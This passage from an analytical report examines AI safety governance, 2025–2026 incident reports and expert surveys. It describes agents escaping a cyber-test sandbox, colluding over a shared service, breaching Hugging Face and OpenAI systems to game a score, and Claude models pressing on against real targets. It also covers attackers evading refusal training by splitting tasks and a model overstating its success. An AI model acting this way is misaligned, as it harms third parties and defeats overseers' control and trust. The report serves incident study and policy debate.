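The documents that companies write to satisfy these laws can be narrower than their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies its risk process to released models, and covers models in internal use only in some cases, when the danger is that a model evades its overseers. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that Anthropic's equivalent document contained no binding provisions on internal use. If he is right, Anthropic's legal framework is weakest on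 internal use, where accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in begin.

Calvin also objected to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which he said would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), thought the leaked draft had good provisions but was not clearly better than no bill, because of the state law it would displace. Amodei defended Anthropic's record by pointing to its support for SB 53 and its strict biological filters, among other things.

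### Amodei's five principles and the incumbency objection

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test and audit those models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement.
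- The government would pace development by blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

Assessments, audits and embedded evaluators could address both accidents and misuse. The speed limit is mainly aimed at accidents, because it would give people time to study a new model before it helped build the next one. An agency could extend the waiting period. The pacing rule would cover both risks. It would also make a promise much like the one Anthropic dropped in February legally binding on Anthropic and its competitors, which is consistent with the company's reason for dropping it.

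Critics suspect a commercial motive. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that regulations for companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complained that Amodei had much to say about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. Kristy Loke told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the companies' calls for a slower pace was "very suspicious", and she attributes the calls partly to "commercial anxiety".

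The cost of lawyers is probably the weaker part of this objection. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. Anyone able to train a frontier model can afford a compliance department. A speed limit is a harder problem because if every company has to wait the same number of days between models, a challenger can't catch up by working faster. The rule may therefore preserve the current ranking even though it delays the leader just as much.

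That would be a reason to change who controls the rule more than to reject it. Max von Thun, who warned against a "safety cartel", recommends combining safety law with competition rules and requirements that let customers switch providers easily. A government could also have an independent agency set the thresholds and the waiting period, and require it to publish its reasons. Rivals could then challenge a rule that protected the leaders without making anyone safer.

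## Incident reports from 2025 and 2026

Incident reports describe what happened when developers' safety precautions failed. The fullest so far concern the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI and METR, which studied the agents' behaviour, each published a report on August 26, 2026. Together they document what the agents did and which warnings OpenAI missed, but they contain much less about why it missed them.

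### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve hidden data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. But the sandboxes shared one service that supplied software packages.

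The agents found ways to leave messages for one another on that service and to reach the internet through it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, without any person telling them to. About 95 percent of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

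The agents did not need to attack Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to generate the flags, and they could have passed by submitting them, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained each flag. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scoring system to include such a check. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this check, whereas OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on a search for ready-made solutions.

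OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers because they would have blocked the behaviour that ExploitGym measures. The agents also ran without the standard instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. In later experiments, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test.

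Nor were OpenAI's automated monitors reading the agents' written reasoning during these tests. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI had already had several warnings:

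- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board and moving through the network, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- On July 5, after the agents' traffic had crashed the package service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses it had found.
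- On July 7, OpenAI restarted its cyber tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

June 27 was probably the best chance to prevent the accident. The responders knew then, two weeks before the break-in, that agents were moving through the network, but they misjudged how serious this was. The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know how important the message board was, so they repaired the service without dealing with the behaviour that had damaged it.

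Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It announced the break-in on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't tell which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

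OpenAI began investigating on July 19, after an alarm about unusual activity in its own network. In the hours that followed, agents there read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the two incidents. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, the company might have taken longer to learn that it was responsible.

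OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym and shut down the research model. Besides moving resources to safety, it began writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who must approve restarting it. It is also training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

Impossible tasks were a major cause of the accident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited in the required way. Their figure may be higher than 22 percent because OpenAI's scoring accepted a flag no matter how the agent got it, so some impossible tasks could count as solved.

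OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded this kind of behaviour during training. For example, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead and earned a reward. Such behaviour became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

### How a misuse test led to an accident

Tests like ExploitGym measure how much a model could help a criminal, which developers need to know before they can decide which safeguards to put on the product to prevent misuse. For these tests, developers remove the model's filters, which makes the model more dangerous if it escapes. They then depend on containment and monitoring, which are forms of accident prevention, to keep a misuse test safe.

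Both companies' reports largely support this reading. OpenAI says it runs the tests to design safeguards before release. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the same reason for Anthropic's tests, and adds that running them without the usual safeguards is safe only if the containment works.

But the July test was meant to do more than protect against misuse. It mainly tested a research model that had no customers to misuse it. Knowing what such a model can do also helps a developer contain it.

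The behaviour had also appeared earlier, in training that had nothing to do with hacking. On May 8, an agent couldn't open the online files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to reach them by breaking through the package service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing protein database. By late May, agents in an unrelated training run were using Hugging Face access tokens they had found exposed online. The misuse test provided the impossible hacking tasks and removed the filters, but OpenAI's models already tended to look for forbidden ways around obstacles.

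The filters can help prevent both accidents and misuse. METR thinks OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not investigate this. Leaving the filters on during tests that don't require turning them off could therefore prevent some accidents with little extra effort.

### Anthropic's breaches and similar cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The earliest incident was in April. All three involved tests with Irregular, a contractor that builds cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

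The three models responded differently:

- Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the internet it saw was simulated.
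- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it had concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic describes these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models acted on false information. That fairly describes how the attacks began, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real. AISI's later simulations also weaken this explanation for Mythos 5, which kept attacking even after researchers added evidence that the target was a real person.

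OpenAI's agents escaped containment by exploiting unknown weaknesses, and better software might have stopped them. Anthropic's agents got out through an internet connection that was already open. Testing the connection before the exercise would probably have prevented this, and Anthropic lists that check among the measures it could have taken.

Other developers have had similar accidents. Meta has disclosed that its models hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported in September that an OpenAI agent had got past the controls on a portal for Australian health insurance statistics and opened non-public files, though there was no sign of patient records among them. This news came after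 OpenAI had published its long report on Hugging Face, so a detailed report on one accident doesn't mean the public knows about the others.

### Deliberate attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made the main decisions. It also found that Claude sometimes overstated its success, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work.

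The espionage group GTG-1002 got past Claude's training to refuse by dividing the attack into harmless-looking tasks and telling Claude that it was helping a security company test its defences. Anthropic's accidents in 2026 also happened because the models had false information about what their actions would do, but Anthropic had supplied it by mistake. A model that was better at detecting when its instructions didn't match the evidence might help prevent both kinds of incident.

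The table compares this campaign with the two best-documented sets of accidents.

| | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's test breaches | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | The earliest in April 2026 | Anthropic detected it in September 2025 |
| Setting | OpenAI's own cyber test | Cyber tests with Irregular | Customer accounts |
| Safeguards missing or defeated | Classifiers off, reasoning unmonitored, sandbox breached | Classifiers off, internet connection left open | Refusal training, which the attackers evaded |
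| Harm | Code run on 41 servers, four private repositories copied | Access to three organisations' systems | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets |
| Detection | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic's review of old records | Anthropic's monitoring of customers |
| Delay in telling those affected | Nine days from the start of the attack | Three days from discovery, but about three months or more from the earliest breach | Anthropic notified them during a ten-day investigation |

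The nine-day delay did relatively little harm because Hugging Face had already found and stopped the attack itself. The organisations in Anthropic's case were worse off. The two that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything, so for months they had no reason to change the stolen credentials or repair the weaknesses. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

More recent reports of deliberate attacks are less certain. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an AI agent that allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. The Spanish data protection agency is investigating. The incident would count as misuse if a person told the agent to get the data, and as an accident if the agent exceeded its instructions.

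Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* summarises a claim by David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency. He said on television that AI agents had broken into an unnamed company, stolen its data and encrypted all its files within 14 minutes. The company reportedly took about four and a half hours to notice. Nobody has independently verified this account. If it is accurate, the company suffered more direct damage than Hugging Face did, because it lost the use of its files.

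In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude for weapons development, surveillance and fraud. This suggests that misuse covers a wider range of harms than the known accidents, most of which involve computer systems. But it doesn't show whether misuse or accidents do more harm overall, since data on the severity of such crimes are scarce.

The known accidents and the espionage campaign were roughly similar in technical seriousness, since AI systems gained access to private networks in both. Their consequences probably differed, because a spy agency looks for information it can use against its targets, whereas OpenAI's agents were working toward a better test score and had little use for most of what they took. Accidents can still cause severe damage, as when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database.

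### The argument that coverage exaggerates the danger

Some people close to these events consider them less sinister than they sound. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told reporters he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). The American law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry-wide pattern.

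METR's report gives another reason for caution. Its three investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read and summarise them. They warn that the model may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. It may also have made the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was, so the errors could go in either direction.

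The scale of the attack can also be misleading. It involved 700 agents, but OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, only 3.5 percent took part. But among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for several hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part. Most agents apparently never found the board, so the low overall share doesn't show that most would have refused.

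Companies may also benefit from emphasising how powerful their models are. OpenAI's report recommends wider use of AI for cyber defence, which OpenAI sells. But OpenAI is not the only source for the main facts. Hugging Face announced the break-in before it knew who was responsible, and both companies found the same stolen credentials in their investigations.

The law firm's caution was reasonable in July but is less justified now, because Meta has since disclosed similar behaviour and AISI has found it in one of its own exercises. These cases show that unauthorised hacking during cyber tests is a problem at several organisations. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary use, where agents usually have easier tasks and more safeguards.

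### Ignorance, error, lack of resources and haste

Ignorance contributed to both companies' accidents. OpenAI didn't know about the weaknesses in its package service, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the internet connection was open. Some of this ignorance was avoidable. People at OpenAI had seen the message board in May and again in June, but the information didn't reach the leaders who needed it in July.

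There is also strong evidence of error. OpenAI's staff misjudged the June 27 alarm. OpenAI also gave agents impossible tasks and rewarded some of them for cheating. Anthropic failed to agree with its contractor on whether a test had internet access. These mistakes would be dangerous even at a company with no competitors.

The evidence for a lack of resources is weaker. OpenAI may have left its monitors off to save computing power, but it doesn't give that reason in either of its reports, and it extended the monitors widely within weeks of the break-in. Anthropic found all three of its incidents within a day of starting its review. It evidently had the resources for such a review, so it more likely hadn't done one earlier because nobody had thought it necessary.

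OpenAI's restart on July 7 looks hasty, because responders had found only two days earlier that agents controlled an important internal service. After the July 19 alarm, by contrast, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely. The company may have restarted quickly because it was unwilling to lose time, or because it believed it had fixed the problem. The reports don't include the discussion behind the decision, so it isn't possible to tell from them which explanation is right.

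Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's report lists competition as a cause, but this is only weak evidence that competition was unimportant. OpenAI conducted its investigation with outside lawyers and may face legal action, so it had little reason to write that it had put speed ahead of safety. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company the week the report came out, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

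METR couldn't fill this gap. OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded to the warnings. METR has proposed wider investigations that would look for root causes in training and test whether a developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that these could take weeks or months. To establish the role of competition, investigators would also need internal schedules, messages and minutes like those that revealed the pressure on Boeing.

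Barkett and colleagues treat the break-in as an example of organisations gradually accepting warning signs as normal. The June 27 decision fits that explanation because staff saw forbidden behaviour and let it continue. The July 5 response fits it less well because the leaders had not understood what the message board meant.

Competition could also have contributed without any cut to the safety budget. OpenAI trained its research model to be persistent, presumably because customers value agents that can finish long, difficult tasks. In its report, the company describes persistence as valuable but acknowledges that it can make misaligned behaviour worse. On ExploitGym, agents that worked for longer were more likely to find the message board. If developers compete to sell persistent agents, they may all make this kind of accident more likely, even if each spends generously on safety. The incident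 reports are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

### Why counts of incidents can't give accident rates

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55 percent. This increase alone doesn't show that AI became more dangerous, because the rate of incidents also depends on how many tasks AI systems performed. If use tripled between the two years, incidents per task fell by almost half, but if use grew by 20 percent, they rose by about 29 percent.

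The database includes both accidents and misuse, so its total can rise because of fraud even if accidents become rarer. The total also depends on what people notice and report. Anthropic's breaches of April 2026 would not have appeared in any database if the company hadn't searched its old records in July. A careful developer can therefore appear to have a worse safety record than one that never looks for incidents.

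Delays in disclosure also make the trend harder to see. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, has collected 59 publicly reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Many accidents from the last two months of any year are therefore likely to become public only in the following year. Only 24 percent of the disclosures, or about 14, fully explained the root cause, which is too few to estimate reliably how often ignorance, error or haste is to blame.

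The number of incidents in a database also depends on what counts as one incident. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically written entry in an incident monitor, is dated September and counts all three of Anthropic's breaches as one event. Another database could reasonably count three incidents, one for each organisation, or six, one for each run. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one accident or several, because the agents also got into OpenAI's own network and a container belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

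Anthropic's review is unusual because it includes the number of runs as well as the number of failures. Six breaches in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. AISI's 10 cases in 122 runs is about one in 12, nearly 2,000 times as high. The two rates can't be used to compare how careful the organizations were, because they describe different models, exercises and definitions of harm, but they do show how much an accident rate depends on the task and the setting. To learn whether accidents are becoming more common, researchers would need developers to repeat the same kind of review regularly, using the same definitions, and to publish the results even when they find nothing.

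## What experts and company staff say

Most of the AI risk experts and company staff described here think that safety needs more effort, but they say much less about how to divide that effort between preventing accidents and preventing misuse. This section reports their views because company budgets and incident counts don't show how much safety work AI developers should do, or what kind.

### A panel of 272 experts

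*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study that recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, a person needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. The study's three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those they said they knew well. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would continue their existing practices, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses,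 or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for the four risks most relevant here, with 95 percent confidence intervals where the study reports them as numbers.

| Risk | Closest category | Experts in this field | Existing practices | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Accidents and misuse | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
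| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Misalignment | Accidents | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural risk | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity. All three scored 3.49 out of 5, between "substantial" and "severe". A few very worried experts can pull such averages well above the typical view. The study reports that median scores for expected harm cluster around "substantial", which means up to 99 deaths or $100 million in losses. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was.

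These results don't establish that misuse is more dangerous than accidents. The figure for misalignment lies inside the interval for weapons and cyberattacks, and the groups of experts who rated the two only partly overlapped. Dangerous capabilities can't be counted under just misuse or just accidents, because the definition covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and technical failures.

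The scale may also make misuse look worse. In MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts considered ten types of harm, from deaths to loss of privacy. They were told to go by the most severe type, so a loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic even if nobody died. One expert noted that a million software engineers on $100,000 a year would lose that much in a year of unemployment. Another wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to over $100 billion in five years. If other experts reasoned in the same way, part of the 21 percent reflects many ordinary crimes rather than one terrible attack. The known accidents with AI agents are too few and too small to reach such a total.

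The figures for different risks also cannot be combined, because the categories overlap. A single attack with an AI-designed weapon, for example, could count under several of them. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under existing practices. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent or more. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining the figures.

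The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general. The researchers invited 826 people directly or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them (20 percent) completed the survey. The other panel members came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. People who nominate themselves probably tend to be concerned about AI already. The researchers also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher probability than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Only nine panel members said they worked at a frontier AI company, so the study contains little inside knowledge of how those companies make decisions.

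The experts were comparatively hopeful about competition. Their average estimate of its chance of causing a catastrophe fell by more than half when they assumed pragmatic efforts, compared with somewhat less than half for the other three risks in the table. But the researchers described these efforts in a single sentence, so some experts may have imagined voluntary tests and others a binding treaty. The expert who expected developers to avoid an AI Three Mile Island suggested that they form a mutual insurance company, owned by its policyholders, which would set minimum standards and police its members. The American nuclear industry's shared insurance fund gives operators a similar reason to care about one another's safety.

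Experts in every speciality could also name up to three risks that worried them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), concentration of power (23.5 percent), and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1 percent). Two of these three are forms of misuse, so the panel leaned slightly in that direction, though almost three quarters of the experts did not name even the most common choice.

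### Who the panel thinks should act

The experts rated responsibility from 1 (none) to 5 (primary). They were asked to consider who ought to deal with a risk, who is able to, and whose actions contribute to it. Developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most of them. Members of the public and others affected by AI received a median of only 2 or 3 for most risks, although the panel considered them highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of them. The panel rated developers moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation.

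The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 percent of answers were within one point of the median and most matched it exactly. The panel agreed most often on extreme ratings. For vulnerability, it reached consensus on 81 percent of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

Some experts disagreed with the majority about who is responsible. One argued that holding regulators responsible for AI fraud is like holding judges responsible for crime, since their job is to hold others accountable for it. Another, writing about weapons and cyberattacks, put the main responsibility on specialised developers and on the companies that run AI systems, which control the access keys, networks and incident response. This expert considered the makers of general-purpose models highly but not primarily responsible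 for preventing misuse.

Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that competition gives companies and governments little incentive to slow down or invest enough in safety. MIT FutureTech concludes that voluntary action is not enough and AI needs enforceable rules. That conclusion is reasonable given the gap between those who can prevent harm and those who suffer it, and it fits the race models. But the researchers did not ask the panel whether any developer had cut its safety work because of a rival, so the ratings provide little direct evidence that developers do this.

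### The employees' letter

People inside the companies are better placed to know about that pressure. In the summer of 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the American government to support an international system for slowing AI development. The signers wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios counted more than 1,200 signers.

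Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the possible speed of AI progress to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow the race. His colleague Alex Zhao drew a parallel with the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to accept catastrophic risks.

The letter is good evidence that many employees feel the pressure of competition. It is weaker evidence of what that pressure does, because it doesn't cite a specific test that a company skipped or a warning that it ignored to keep up with a rival. The signers were also self-selected and a small minority of the staff at these companies. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their careers or never seen the letter.

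OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea. He told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. His support makes the letter more likely to have an effect, but it also makes a signature weaker evidence of the signer's own views. OpenAI employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, and under the letter's terms no company would have to give anything up before its rivals do.

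Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, doubts that the companies mean what they say in public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his remark that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to work against their own public messages. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, admitted in September that the company didn't have such a policy yet. Lobbying costs money and targets specific rules, so it is better evidence of a company's priorities than support for a slowdown that may never come.

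### Staff who left

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on September 8, 2026 that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. In his view, both were racing towards self-improving AI that people may be unable to control.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But Hubinger believed that the company was trying its best. Both had inside knowledge of Anthropic and agreed about the danger, but they disagreed about whether the company was behaving responsibly. The answer depends partly on what a careful company could achieve while its rivals carry on.

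NDTV reported that month that Coxon left before his shares had vested. He apparently gave up money, which makes a financial motive unlikely, but he could be sincere and still be wrong about the risk. Anthropic later decided to move staff to safety projects and postpone its next model. These decisions address part of his complaint, although the company did not present them as a response to him.

David Robinson criticizes OpenAI's working habits more than its goals. In an essay for The Atlantic, he compared AI companies with aviation and nuclear engineering, which learned from disasters to build systems that no single fault or human error can make fail. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that OpenAI and its competitors work with "far less redundancy and rigor". He wants them to rely on safety experts from those fields. He also cited an emergency switch that had failed to stop an AI agent.

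Robinson objects in particular to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems step by step and learning from what happens. The practice can be a sound precaution when early failures are small and engineers can repair them. His objection is strongest for failures that nobody can undo, such as a permanent loss of control, because there would be no later version to improve.

His account also describes how haste can weaken safety without a budget cut. He felt he should have stayed and fought for a different approach, but found this nearly impossible because the company moved so fast. He is only one person, he left dissatisfied, and because he was responsible for transparency, he may not have taken part in the engineering decisions. But his charge that OpenAI's approach is reactive fits the company's own record.

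Current employees have reasons to be less critical, since their pay and often their savings depend on the company. Former employees are freer to speak but may want to justify leaving. Criticism is most convincing when people in both positions make it independently, or when documents support it.

### Objections to slowing down

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". But he said that if AI experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and noted that companies can face civil and criminal liability for what their agents do. He therefore accepts that an unsafe lab should have to stop, but opposes slowing the whole industry.

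Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train these models, so a slowdown could cost it a great deal of revenue. Another weakness of Huang's argument is that it requires someone who can recognise an unsafe laboratory in time and has the power to close it. No American agency has that power, and liability applies only after the harm.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, objected on different grounds. He said that the United States can't pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". In the two-team race model, this attitude is close to the highest level of enmity, at which the race is most dangerous. Bessent's statement confirms the pressure that worries the employees, though he draws the opposite conclusion. His argument counts against pausing alone, but the employees asked for an international system, so it defeats their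 proposal only if China would refuse to join or would cheat without being caught.

The economic stakes also make a slowdown harder to agree on. Axios reported that roughly 40 percent of the value of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so many people who don't work in the industry would lose money if investors reacted badly to a slowdown.

### More safety work, but of which kind?

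Surveys found support for more safety research well before the events of 2026. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, about 70 percent wanted society to give safety research more priority. That result is now mainly of historical interest, and only about 15 percent of those invited responded. Respondents could also ask for more safety research without saying what they would give up for it, and the question did not distinguish between kinds of safety research. Someone worried about rogue agents and someone worried about biological weapons could both answer "more" but disagree about which projects should get priority.

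The company staff who have spoken out mostly emphasise accidents. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had "solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Hubinger and Coxon also worry mainly about systems that people can't control. These staff may know where protection is weakest, but their emphasis may also reflect their jobs. People who work on alignment see its unsolved problems every day, while an employee who investigates criminal customers might put misuse first.

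Altman gave a different reason for slowing down. After the Hugging Face break-in, he said that society might need time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". Hardening includes repairing vulnerable software, which helps against both criminals and runaway agents. Two leaders of the same company can therefore both favour a slower pace but want to use the time differently, so we can't infer from someone's support for a slowdown whether they favour work on preventing accidents or misuse.

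The Delphi panel's worries don't settle how to divide effort either, because the researchers did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. Spending more on a severe risk can be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to reduce it, while a smaller risk may have a cheap remedy. The researchers suggest a further Delphi study in which experts would rate possible measures by effectiveness and practicality. It could reuse the 100 points, with experts this time dividing them between specific projects, such as better monitoring of a developer's own agents and stronger classifiers for dangerous requests.

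## How to divide a safety budget

The best way to divide a safety budget depends partly on its size, since a small budget may cover only the cheapest protection. The two best-known proposals for the total are a fixed share of research spending and an economist's estimate of what the whole economy should spend.

### How much to spend in total

Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which would make safety funding comparable to funding for more capable systems. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, was published in *Science* in May 2024. They argued that problems such as dishonest output and unpredictable behaviour needed dedicated research because they would not go away as models grew. Yet only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications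 were about safety.

The main objection is that this share isn't based on any estimate of how much harm the money would prevent. A third could be far too little if catastrophe is likely and research works well, or wasteful if researchers run out of useful projects. Bengio and colleagues concede that they don't know whether technical work can solve the hardest problems in time. They also list research on accidents, misuse and bias without dividing the money among them. Still, a simple share is easy to remember, and it makes the safety budget grow when a company spends more on capabilities. It would also be a big change. Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6 percent of its research computing power in one week of July 2026, less than a fifth of the proposed share.

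In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimated what the whole economy should spend. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual economic output per person (about $85,000). For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3 percent.

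Jones assumes that spending x reduces the risk of extinction to

(1 − φ)δ + φδ·exp(−αx),

where δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, and α is how effective the money is. In the main case, the risk is 1 percent and half of it is removable. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The model then recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The average recommendation was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in 33.1 percent of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

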